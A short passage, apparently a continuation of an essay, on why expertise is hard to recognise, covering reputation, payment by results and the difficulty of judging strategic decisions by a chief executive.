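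Reputation is easier to use but less reliable. Muthukrishna says people are drawn, like moths, to whoever seems most successful. An established expert's recommendation helps only if you already know which expert to trust. Paying by results doesn't solve the problem either. Arbital points out that a customer can't reliably get the best imaginable nuclear plant design just by writing a good enough contract.

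Expertise in strategy is probably the hardest to recognise. A chief executive may make only five major decisions in a career, so even a perfect record could easily be luck.
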